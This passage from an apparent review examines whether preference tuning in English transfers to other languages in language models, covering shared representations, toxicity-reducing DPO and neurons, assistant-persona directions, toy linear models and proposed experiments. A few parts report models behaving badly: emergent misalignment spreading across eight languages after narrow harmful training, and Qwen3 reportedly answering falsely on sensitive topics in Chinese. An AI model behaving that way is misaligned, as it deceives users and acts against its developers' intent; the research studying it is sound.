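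The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Wendler and colleagues think the shared concepts are biased towards English, and Brinkmann and colleagues consider this likely in models trained mostly on English. Schut and colleagues find that the bias is strong enough to affect which words a model outputs. The evidence best supports a shared space that can form around any mixture of languages but is biased towards the language with the most training text.

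In preference tuning, the best source language depends partly on how strongly the model's shared representation space is centred on English. If the space is fully neutral, preferences taught in Korean should spread to other languages as well as those taught in English, but if it is centred on English, English should work best. Hong and colleagues' reward models did work best when trained on English, but errors in the translated data could also explain that.

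### How sharing arises

Parallel text, meaning the same content in two languages, is one source of sharing. To study its effect in a simple setting, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained models with about 2 million parameters on two invented languages and thousands of invented facts about when and where people were born and died. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then tested the models on each single-language fact in the other language.

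Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. In one comparison, a model trained with 30% of its facts in both languages reached 100%, while a model trained with 8% did not. The difference appeared early in training. The weaker model went through a phase in which its states were grouped by language more than by meaning. To measure this, the researchers divided the similarity between the same fact in two languages by the similarity between versions of that fact within one language. Across training runs, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy in the other language was 0.97.

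Parallel text was one factor, but models also kept languages apart when the language of a text helped predict the answer, as it would if Spanish texts mostly mentioned Spanish cities. Making each city and year equally common in both languages improved recall across languages, even with no parallel facts. Models were also more likely to separate languages that were easy to tell apart. Names, cities and years were written identically in both invented languages, which gave the models common points of reference that German and Chinese often lack.

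Zhou and colleagues' results with monolingual models suggest that much of the structure arises without parallel text. The researchers used about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair to find a rotation that aligned one model's states with the other's. After the rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

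They then rotated an English model's state for one country and copied it into a German model that was completing a sentence about another country's capital. In 85% of cases, this raised the probability that the German model would answer with the first country's capital. Copying a state within the German model did so in 98% of cases, and copying random states did so in about half. The test counts any increase, so the German model did not necessarily name the new capital. Without the rotation, the English states lowered the probability more often than they raised it.

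The models had learned from separate texts, and the non-English texts contained at most about 0.1% English. Their states probably ended up arranged similarly because all languages describe much the same world. If so, a multilingual model doesn't need translations to learn that Paris relates to France as Tokyo does to Japan. It only has to align the arrangements for its languages, and parallel text may help with that. Related languages start out closer, with English and German scoring 0.82 on CKA, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

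Training a model on an additional language can also change how it represents the others. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts lay on 50 scales, such as red to white. For instance, a wedding dress might lie closer to red in a model that has also learned Chinese.

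The bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. This was true whether the researchers matched the amount of English text or the total amount of training. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing between languages, and close to zero in the input word vectors.

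This is evidence against the idea that each new language connects to a fixed, neutral set of concepts. But it doesn't suggest that the model keeps the languages separate, because learning Chinese could then hardly have changed its English concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the languages may also have competed for the same parameters. They trained only one bilingual model per condition and did not test whether any of the differences affect what the models write.

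### A linear example

A small invented model makes the link between internal states and transfer precise. The model turns each harmful request into a state $h$ and computes a score $s = w \cdot h$, where the weights $w$ are the only part that training can change. It refuses with probability $\sigma(s)$. Training on an English request reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{En}})$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

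$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(s_{\text{En}})\big)\, h_{\text{En}}$$

The score for the German translation of the request changes as well, although the model has not trained on it:

$$\Delta s_{\text{De}} = \Delta w \cdot h_{\text{De}} = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(s_{\text{En}})\big)\,(h_{\text{En}} \cdot h_{\text{De}})$$

The change is proportional to the inner product of the two states, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the table, the first entry of each state represents the meaning of the request, and each of the others is specific to one language. All three states have the same length. The weights start at zero, so the model initially refuses half the time in every language, and $\eta$ is 0.4.

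| Language of the request | State | Inner product with English | Score after one step | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Close language | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Distant language | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

More English training does not change these proportions. When the English score reaches 3, the model refuses 95% of the time in English, 92% in the close language and 77% in the distant one. One more training step on a translated request raises the refusal rate to 93% in the close language and 84% in the distant one. The German and Swahili results in *GRPO Beyond English* follow the same pattern.

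The example also shows why a high CKA score doesn't guarantee transfer. Suppose the same rotation is applied to all of the close language's states, and the state in the example becomes (0, 0, 1, 2). The rotation preserves the states' lengths and the distances between them, so CKA stays the same. But the inner product with English is now zero, so English training has no effect on the close language.

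In a real model, training also changes the states. For a small training step, the same formula holds with gradients in place of the states. A gradient is a vector of how much an output or a loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. When Blum and colleagues calculated their similarity score from gradients, it had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy in the other language. Gradients may also explain the mixed results of Veitsman and colleagues. The gradients for making languages more similar were often nearly at right angles to those for the task, so a step towards one goal did little for the other.

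### How translated data can create sharing

Translated data is parallel text, so it may help create the shared representations that let preferences learned in English transfer to other languages. Suppose translations move the distant language's state from (1, 0, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 0, 1). Its inner product with the English state doubles from 2 to 4, so each later step of English training affects it twice as much. The translated data would then have caused some of the transfer, even if it taught no preferences in that language.

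Translated data could also help a third language without changing any states. If the invented model trains equally on English and the close language, their language-specific entries get less weight relative to the meaning they share. The distant language's score then reaches 44% of the English score, up from 40% after training on English alone. This may partly explain why Dang and colleagues' five-language data helped in the 18 languages they left out, but the effect here is far too small to account for their result.

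The evidence that parallel text leads models to share representations across languages comes from tiny models trained from scratch on invented languages. Preference tuning uses far less text than pretraining and starts from a model whose representations of different languages already overlap, so translated preference data may add little. Translated web pages and other parallel text in the pretraining data seem more likely to matter.

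The two explanations are hard to separate because translated data may help create shared representations. Finding these representations in a finished model therefore does not show that translation was unimportant. If German answers get worse when a developer removes the German translations from the preference data, the model may have lost what those translations taught it directly, or some of its ability to apply English preferences in German.

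## Whether trained behaviour sits in the shared part

A model can represent plurals or capital cities in the same way in every language and still learn separately for each language how polite to be or what to refuse. Evidence of shared concepts therefore doesn't show that preference tuning changes them. To show that, researchers have to study how models internally produce behaviour that tuning has affected. The most detailed work of this kind is on toxic language.

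### Toxicity training in English

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach tuned six models with DPO on 24,576 English comparisons. Each comparison had the opening of a text, a non-toxic continuation as the preferred answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Some prompts were professional translations from English, while others targeted toxicity specific to one culture.

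The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Parameters trained | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | All | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | All | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | Adapters | 49.2 | 14.5 |
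| Llama 2, 7 billion | Adapters | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Adapters | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | Adapters | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The percentages are high partly because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. The average toxicity of mGPT's continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.121 to 0.028.

The four larger models improved less. To save computing power, Li and colleagues left these models' original parameters fixed and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. When they trained the smaller BLOOM model with and without adapters, the version with adapters stayed more toxic, so the training method probably explains some of the gap between small and large models.

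The models may have learned a particular style as well as learning to avoid toxicity. After tuning, mGPT continued both an English threat and its Spanish translation with text that reads like a news report. The English continuation ends "she said, according to the release." The training comparisons started from Wikipedia text, and a model that writes more like a reference work or a newspaper will also score as less toxic. A change of style would still be transfer from English, but it might not involve the model's representation of toxicity.

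### Neurons that respond in several languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, whose output is a sum:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state for a token. The key vector $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to. The function $g$ turns the inner product $k_j \cdot x$ into an activation, which is large when the state matches the pattern and near zero when it doesn't. The neuron then adds the value vector $v_j$, scaled by the activation, to the state. As with the logit lens, researchers can read a value vector as words by checking which tokens it makes more likely.

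In an invented example, a neuron's key vector has an inner product of 3 with the state for an English insult and 2 with the state for the same insult in Spanish. Its value vector makes swear words in both languages more likely. If English training halves the key vector, the inner products fall to 1.5 and 1, so the neuron promotes swear words less in Spanish too.

To find neurons like this, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's final layer, which gave them a direction for toxicity. The classifier was right 94% of the time, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so always answering "not toxic" would have done almost as well. From mGPT's 196,608 neurons, they took the 100 whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity direction, then kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

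Several of the 36 promote related words in many languages at once. One makes words for sex more likely in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian. But the researchers could not assign a theme to at least 12, and some of the themes they assigned, such as exclamations and legislation, have little to do with toxicity.

They then lowered the activations of all 36 neurons by a fixed amount while the model wrote. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of just four neurons linked to sex turned harmless continuations of "I want to" into sexually explicit ones in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. These neurons therefore influence what mGPT writes in several languages.

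Before DPO, the 36 neurons were active in many of the languages. After DPO on English alone, their activations were lower in all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that English tuning works in other languages because it suppresses neurons that are also active in those languages. They studied these neurons only in mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that they tuned in full, so the results do not show that the same mechanism operates in the larger models they tuned with adapters.

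### How much of the effect these neurons explain

Suppressing toxic neurons can reduce toxicity, but DPO might reduce it in some other way. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models, using the same set of English comparisons. In each original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activations to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this change should lower toxicity almost as much as DPO itself.

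| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small changes spread across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the model's state further from the toxicity direction than before, and the rest pushed it closer. Toxicity fell overall because the first group's combined effect was larger. When Yang and colleagues copied only that group's changes into the original models, toxicity fell to between 0.138 and 0.278, roughly as low as after DPO.

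These results count against an explanation based on a few dozen neurons, but they are compatible with sharing between languages. DPO barely altered the value vectors, each of which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Tuning therefore left the direction of each neuron's output almost unchanged and mainly adjusted how active the neurons are. If many of the value vectors are multilingual, thousands of small adjustments made for English could add up to a large effect in German. However, Yang and colleagues used only English prompts, so they did not test whether the adjustments work together the same way in other languages.

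Small groups of neurons may matter more for other behaviours. In two 8-billion-parameter models, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the safety behaviour in languages other than English to a small set of neurons shared with English.

### Which languages became less toxic

If English tuning works through shared states, it should work best in languages that the model represents most like English. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 toxic prompts available in every language. For each Korean prompt, for example, they found the English prompt with the most similar state in mGPT and checked whether it was the correct translation. They averaged each language's accuracy on this test across all layers. The correlation between that accuracy and the language's percentage drop in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT and ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 in BLOOM and Llama 2.

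A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in how much the languages improved (0.73² is 0.53). The correlation may also reflect other causes. Languages related to English, such as Dutch and Spanish, had both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest drops in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and mGPT had seen less text in these four than in the others. The model may be worse at those languages, which could weaken the effect of tuning even if its representations were perfectly shared. The toxicity classifier doesn't support low-resource languages, so the study could not test the cases where transfer is most likely to fail.

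Refusal signals inside models are likewise close to parallel in well-supported languages and weaker in some low-resource ones, including the Bashkir and Tajik that Ivanova (2026) tested in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Developers train a model to avoid toxic text and also to behave like a helpful assistant. This assistant persona has its own direction in the model's activation space. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted this direction separately in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B, a tuned model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

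They asked the model 50 questions in each language, such as how to maintain friendships. The model answered once as itself and again while playing each of 30 roles, including a prisoner, a shaman and an alien. Another language model picked out the answers in which it fully played the role. The researchers averaged the internal states at layer 32, in the middle of the model, for each kind of answer and took the difference:

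$$a_L = \bar{h}_L^{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_L^{\text{roles}}$$

Here $L$ is the language. Both averages come from text in the same language, so anything that only marks the text as, say, Swahili should mostly cancel out, leaving a direction that points from playing a character towards being the assistant.

The cosine similarity between a language's direction and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743 over the 30 languages. The directions from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, so most of the difference between languages isn't random variation. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so even the Swahili direction has a good deal in common with the English one.

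Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Adapting the formula for correcting noisy correlations between languages raises the similarity between Swahili and English only from 0.378 to 0.41 (0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886)), so noise explains very little of Swahili's distance from English.

These similarities also give a rough idea of how much English training would affect other languages. In the simplest case, moving the model's states along the English direction moves them 91% as far along the Spanish direction and 38% as far along the Swahili one.

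The directions also had similar meanings. Yoo and colleagues used a method related to the logit lens to find the words that best matched each direction. In 30 of the 31 languages, the top match was one of five English nouns, most often "recommendations" or "policies".

### Resource level and other causes

Similarity to English rose with a language's share of web pages, which Yoo and colleagues used to estimate its resource level. Average similarity was 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. The correlation with web share was 0.774. It was 0.834 in Gemma 2 27B but only 0.482 in Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen's direction was also shorter in low-resource languages, meaning its ordinary answers differed less from its answers in character.

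One possible reason is that the model is worse at playing roles in these languages. It fully played the role in 82% of answers in high-resource languages and 38% in low-resource ones, so the low-resource directions are based on fewer answers. But the correlation between web share and similarity was still 0.774 when the researchers used every answer.

Another possibility is how the model splits text into tokens. It needs more tokens for the same amount of text in low-resource languages, and the number of tokens per character correlated with similarity to English at −0.875, more strongly than web share did. When Yoo and colleagues put both measures into one statistical model, each had an independent effect, and the two effects were about the same size.

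*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) also suggests that this effect of tokenization is real. It compares models with different tokenizers, the components that do this splitting. Tokenizers built for five languages gave more similar states across languages in the early and middle layers than one built for 419 languages. Some of Swahili's distance from English may therefore come from how the tokenizer splits Swahili words rather than from the assistant persona.

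The figures also depend on how researchers extract the direction. Yoo and colleagues tried a second method, which contrasts the assistant with only five roles that are very unlike it. With it, average similarity to English was 0.918 for high-resource languages and 0.713 for low-resource ones. When both methods were applied to the same low-resource language, the two directions had an average similarity of 0.596, barely higher than the 0.577 between low-resource languages and English under the main method. The ranking by resource level seems reliable, but the size of the differences does not.

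Poor translation could produce the same ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the questions and role instructions from English, and no native speakers checked them. If "hedonist" were mistranslated in Burmese, the model would play a different role, and the Burmese direction would differ from the English one for that reason alone. Such errors are probably most common in low-resource languages.

### The Chinese exception

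Chinese has one of the largest shares of web pages, yet its direction had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average similarity to the directions for the other 29 non-English languages was even lower, at 0.509, while those 29 averaged 0.785 with each other.

The Chinese direction, however, was the longest of all 31, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, so the model distinguishes more sharply between assistant and role in Chinese than in any other language. Alibaba probably trained Qwen on even more Chinese text than the web share suggests. A language with a lot of training text can therefore have a strong assistant persona that differs from the English one. This is a problem for any account in which more training text always brings a language closer to English.

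Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include more rule-following, since Qwen3 models refuse to answer or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. This would be consistent with the models having learned somewhat different preferences from Chinese data, but the researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not test the idea.

For the same reason, the similarities between the other languages do not favour either explanation. Alibaba may have translated its English preference data into Spanish, or it may have tuned the model mostly on English and Chinese, and the persona transferred. The study also examined only tuned models, so the directions may have been at least as similar before preference tuning. The toxicity study avoids the first problem because its researchers controlled the tuning data, which was only in English.

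### Values in English and Chinese

There is less evidence on whether models share representations of social values. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, looked in four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for neurons linked to 12 Chinese social values like those in C-Voices. They gave the models dilemmas in English and Chinese, each with the choice that upholds the value and a reason for it, and recorded how often every neuron was active for each value. They then calculated the neuron's entropy:

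$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{12} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is value $k$'s share of the neuron's activity. A neuron equally active for all 12 values has an entropy of about 2.48, and one active only for patriotism has an entropy of 0. The researchers kept the neurons with the lowest entropy.

Switching off the neurons for a value generally reduced the models' support for choices that upheld that value more than it reduced their support for other values. This happened in both languages, though more clearly in some models than in others. Switching off the neurons found with Chinese text had the larger effect, which Hu and colleagues attribute to stronger signals from Chinese text about Chinese values. But they also kept 2% of neurons for Chinese and only 1.5% for English, so they had a third more neurons to switch off in Chinese.

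These experiments show that particular neurons affect value judgements in each language, but not that the two languages use the same neurons. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between neurons for different values, such as justice and the rule of law, within each language. To test for sharing, they would have needed to compare the English neurons for a value such as patriotism with the Chinese neurons for the same value. They would also have needed a baseline, because about 2% of the English neurons would match Chinese ones if both sets were chosen at random. They did not examine the base models, so the neurons could already have had these effects after pretraining.

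The models' choices suggest that sharing is incomplete. Patriotism received more support in Chinese than in English, while prosperity and dedication received less.

### Why similarity is not enough

How much of a model's internal representation is shared across languages also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) examines models after extra training meant to make their representations of different languages more alike. For general-knowledge questions, the internal states for different languages merged in the middle layers. For questions about everyday culture, they stayed largely separate in the middle layers, even in the most strongly aligned model, and only began to merge in deeper ones. Preferences about safety or accuracy may therefore spread across languages more easily than preferences about how to address a boss, although the study did not test preferences.

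A model can represent two languages similarly and still fail to transfer what it learns in one to the other. *mOthello* (2024) describes small models that learned the board game Othello from moves written in several artificial languages. Giving the languages some shared tokens made the models' internal states more similar across languages but did not produce transfer. Transfer occurred only when the models also wrote their predictions in one common set of tokens. English and German mostly use different words, which could limit transfer between them in the same way.

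Directions have the same limitation. In the invented example below, each direction points from playing a role to being the assistant. Each has three numbers, and the model's later layers use only the first.

| Language | Direction | Similarity to English | Effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 4, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| Language A | (1, 0, 4) | 0.06 | +1 |
| Language B | (−1, 4, 0) | 0.88 | −1 |

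Language A's direction is almost at right angles to the English one but has exactly the same effect, while Language B's is close to the English one but has the opposite effect. Such extreme cases are unlikely in a real model, where the later layers use far more than one number. But cosine similarity gives every part of a direction equal weight, including parts that don't affect the model's output, so a similarity of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of the behaviour is shared.

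The toxicity results are stronger evidence of sharing because the researchers changed the model and measured what it wrote. They also show that the degree of sharing varies, since English-only training reduced toxicity much more in some languages than in others. The persona directions follow a similar pattern, with Chinese as a clear exception. English training is therefore likely to carry over more fully to Spanish than to Swahili, but the geometry of a finished model is not enough to determine the size or cause of that gap.

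## Training experiments that separate the explanations

Researchers who control a model's training data can test the two explanations more directly than researchers who study a finished model. The main design starts from one base model and produces four versions that differ only in their preference data:

- The untuned version gets no preference tuning.
- The English-only version trains on English comparisons.
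- The translated version trains on the same English comparisons and on German translations of them.
- The native version trains on comparisons that English speakers wrote and judged in English, and on others that German speakers wrote and judged independently in German.

The researchers then test every version in English, German and a held-out language, Korean.

| Version | Test language | Prediction if translation explains the similarity | Prediction if shared representations explain it |
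|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | All three | Answers differ between languages | Answers differ between languages |
| English-only | English | Large change | Large change |
| English-only | German and Korean | Little change | Large change |
| Translated | English | Large change | Large change |
| Translated | German | Large change | Little more change than in the English-only version |
| Translated | Korean | Little change | Large change |
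| Native | English and German | Each language follows its own judges | Each language also moves towards the other's judges |
| Native | Korean | Little change | Change towards what both groups of judges prefer |

The explanations' predictions differ most for languages in which a model has no preference data. If training on English preference data alone changes a model's German answers, or training on translated data that includes no Korean changes its Korean answers, translated data in those languages cannot be the cause.

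The native version can separate the explanations only on questions where English and German speakers disagree. Both groups will prefer an answer that warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, so the answers should be similar under either explanation. They may disagree about how formally to address a boss. If the model's German messages become more casual than German judges like, the English comparisons have probably influenced them.

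The native and translated versions also differ in more than the judgements, because the German speakers write their own prompts and answers. To isolate the effect of the judgements, researchers could train a fifth version on German speakers' judgements of the translated comparisons.

An instruction-tuned model is easier to test than a true base model, but its developer may already have trained it on translated preferences. A base model may continue a prompt instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did when asked for a story about a frog. Researchers can avoid this problem by preparing two answers, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and measuring the difference between the log-probabilities that each version of the model assigns to them, $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$.

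### The share of the effect obtained without translation

The English-only and translated versions give a simple measure of how much translation adds. Let $U$, $E$ and $T$ be the rates of some behaviour in German, such as refusing harmful requests, in the untuned, English-only and translated versions. The share of the effect obtained without translation is

$$R = \frac{E - U}{T - U}$$

Suppose the three versions refuse 20%, 62% and 70% of harmful German requests (invented numbers). Then $R$ = 42/50 = 0.84, so the English comparisons alone produced 84% of the change produced by English comparisons and translations together. An $R$ near 0 favours the translation explanation, and one near 1 favours shared representations. $R$ can exceed 1 if translation errors make the version trained with translations worse than the English-only one.

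An $R$ of 0.84 does not mean that shared representations caused 84% of the translated version's improvement. Suppose the researchers train another version on the German translations alone, and it refuses 68% of the requests. By the same calculation, the translations alone would have produced 96% of the improvement (48/50). The two figures add up to 180%, so they can't be shares of one total. In this case, either set of data alone would have produced most of the improvement, and the refusal rates can't show how much of it to credit to each.

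The ratio is also imprecise when the test has few prompts or the effect is small. With 100 prompts per version, $R$ in the invented example has a margin of error of about 0.24, not counting variation between training runs.

### Versions that researchers have trained

Weeber and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first half of this design, using political opinions. They asked whether opinions transfer between a model's languages or the model has separate opinions in each. Similar answers from a finished model fit both hypotheses, because separate opinions could agree by chance or because of how the developer trained the model. So the researchers used DPO with only English data to shift Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B politically left or right.

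The training data consisted of 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos. When the goal was to move a model to the right, the preferred answer was to agree with the right-leaning statements and disagree with the left-leaning ones. Half of the preferred answers therefore expressed agreement, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

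On most issues, the models' answers shifted in the intended direction, and by similar amounts in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Phi's answers did not differ significantly between languages after training. Llama's differed significantly on only one issue, the welfare state, after it was trained to give right-leaning answers. When the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of choosing an answer, the average views expressed also shifted as intended.

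This is strong evidence against separate opinions in these five languages. But the starting models were already instruction-tuned, and $R$ cannot be calculated without a translated version. Weeber and colleagues say their experiments do not identify the mechanism behind the transfer. They expect languages with less pretraining text to follow English closely too, but English-only toxicity training worked less well in several such languages. They contrast their result with a 2024 study by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, who tuned models on Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian text and found that cultural values changed differently across twelve test languages.

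In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) measured an equivalent of $R$ for training on test questions instead of preferences. They tuned nine instruction-tuned models on one test in one language at a time, using four tests and 11 languages. They trained on the same questions in every language and kept separate questions for evaluation. Training on a test in one language raised scores on that test in the other languages by 1.25 points on average. This was about 62% of the gain from training in the language being evaluated, which implies a direct gain of only about 2 points.

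At least two of the tests were machine translations, so training directly in German resembles training on translated data alone. The 62% is an average over all source languages, not just English. It includes some failures, with scores falling by at least one point in 7.1% of cases.

Other studies imply quite different values. The puzzle results in *GRPO Beyond English* give ratios of 0.87 for German and 0.54 for Swahili, and Dang and colleagues' DPO results give a ratio of about 0.27. Most of the preferred answers in their multilingual data were not translations, so that data only roughly matches the translated version. These ratios measure different behaviours in different models, so there is no reason to expect a single value.

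| Study | Behaviour | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Toxicity | Untuned, English-only |
| Weeber and colleagues | Political opinions | Instruction-tuned only, English-only |
| Dang and colleagues | General helpfulness | Instruction-tuned only, English-only, partly translated |
| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | Test accuracy | Instruction-tuned only, English-only, translated |
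| Guo and colleagues | Answers about culture | No added tuning, translated, native |

None of these studies compares all four versions using matched prompts. The native version is the hardest to train because few researchers have released preference data that people wrote and judged in several languages without translation. Guo and colleagues released such data, but their native and translated data cover different questions. Hong and colleagues compared English and translated preferences closely, though mainly in reward models.

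The results of training on translated data can also depend on which parts researchers translate. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* reports that safety training worked better when the reasoning in the example answers was translated as well as the prompts. That experiment trained models to imitate examples, without preference tuning.

### A habit taught in one language

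Tuning a model on ordinary English preferences may only bring out behaviour it had already learned in German during pretraining. To rule this out, researchers can teach the model an arbitrary, harmless habit. In English comparisons about cooking, for example, the preferred answer could always end with a sentence about lighthouses. Hardly any German text links recipes to lighthouses, so if the model's German recipes end with a sentence about a *Leuchtturm* after tuning, the habit must have come from the English comparisons.

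The habit has to depend on meaning. If the preferred answers ended with a symbol such as §, the model could reproduce it in German simply because both languages use the same token. Researchers should also check that German answers about cars don't mention lighthouses. They could train a second copy of the model to mention windmills instead. Each copy should then mention, in German, the building it was trained to mention.

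A positive result would show that a preference can spread between languages without translation, but not that refusals or politeness spread the same way. A negative result would also be hard to generalise from, because a model might learn such an odd habit as a fixed string of English words.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses a similar design for grammar. The models train on a first language and then on English sentences that fit two rules, one where the verb agrees with its subject and one where it agrees with the nearest noun. In one condition, the first-language sentences fit only the subject rule, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here". In the other, they fit both rules too. If models in the first condition follow the subject rule more often in English than those in the second, they must have learned it from the first language. The first language is German, Japanese, Russian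 or English, and English is included to measure how much transfers within a single language.

A preference experiment could work the same way. The preferred answers would be shorter and more polite in the German comparisons, but more polite regardless of length in the English ones. If the model then favours long, polite answers over short, rude ones in German, the English data has affected how it generalises from the German data.

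Some studies of emergent misalignment come close to the taught-habit design. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes training 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya models on English data of this kind and testing them in eight languages, including Turkish, Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behaviour appeared in all eight and was strongest in those where the models' internal states overlapped most with a direction associated with misalignment. This supports shared representations, but people write harmful text in all of these languages, so the training may have brought out behaviour the models had already learned in each one.

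Misalignment is also hard to measure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models after training on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall scores could behave badly in very different ways. They also warn that the results depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. In a multilingual study, a model that had become worse at writing Yoruba could therefore seem more misaligned in Yoruba than it was.

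Training on narrow tasks does not always transfer well, even between related languages. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports that a model tuned in English to estimate how familiar words are to people gave progressively worse estimates in Spanish, German and Dutch.

### The Socratic persona

Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, taught a model a conversational habit and tested it in seven languages. The aim was a Socratic persona that answers excuses and complaints with a short question. For example, when a user promised to start exercising on Monday, the tuned model replied "How many days?" Malíčková first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 1,458 conversations, then ran DPO on 440 comparisons that favoured a brief question over a long, compliant answer. These are the results of the main test of transfer:

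| Language | Replies ending in a question mark, out of 10 | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 | 4.1 |
| English | 3 | 4.8 |
| French | 2 | 5.3 |
| Italian | 1 | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0 | 3.2 |
| German | 0 | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 5.8 |

The paper treats Slovak as the language of training and the results in other languages as transfer. But the model asked no questions in Slovak, so this test provides no evidence that it had learned the habit in that language. Elsewhere the paper calls the training data multilingual, in which case Spanish and English may not have been held out. It also claims robust transfer to closely related languages, though Slovak is the only Slavic language of the seven.

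Ten replies per language are too few to establish that the habit was absent, because a model that asks a question 25% of the time has about a 6% chance of asking none in ten replies. A later test counted a question at any point in a longer conversation. The rate was about 48% in both English and German, but still 6.9% in Slovak.

Brevity was more consistent. The original model's replies averaged more than 18 words, while the tuned model's averaged fewer than six in every language. If the training data was entirely Slovak, this would be a clear case of transfer, but the paper's descriptions of the data conflict. Short replies and questions are also common in ordinary text, so neither habit is arbitrary. The experiment provides almost no evidence for either explanation.

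### Opposite preferences in two languages

Researchers can also teach a model opposite preferences in two languages. For example, the English comparisons could reward recommending tea and the German ones coffee. If the model can't learn a separate preference for each language, the two sets of comparisons will counteract each other, and it may recommend both drinks about equally often.

A model that learns to recommend tea in English and coffee in German may still share representations between the two languages, because its internal states also encode the language of the input. Schut and colleagues tested whether a state is roughly the sum of a meaning part and a language part. If it is, the meaning part could identify a question about drinks in either language, and the language part could determine which drink the model recommends.

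A small linear model shows how this works. Its state $h$ for a question about drinks is (2, 1) in English and (2, −1) in German, where the first entry represents the meaning and the second the language. It recommends tea with probability $\sigma(w \cdot h)$ and coffee otherwise. The weights $w$ start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.4.

| Stage of training | Tea in English | Tea in German |
|---|---|---|
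| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| After one step towards tea in English | 73% | 65% |
| After one further step towards coffee in German | 56% | 33% |
| When the weights reach (0, 3) | 95% | 5% |

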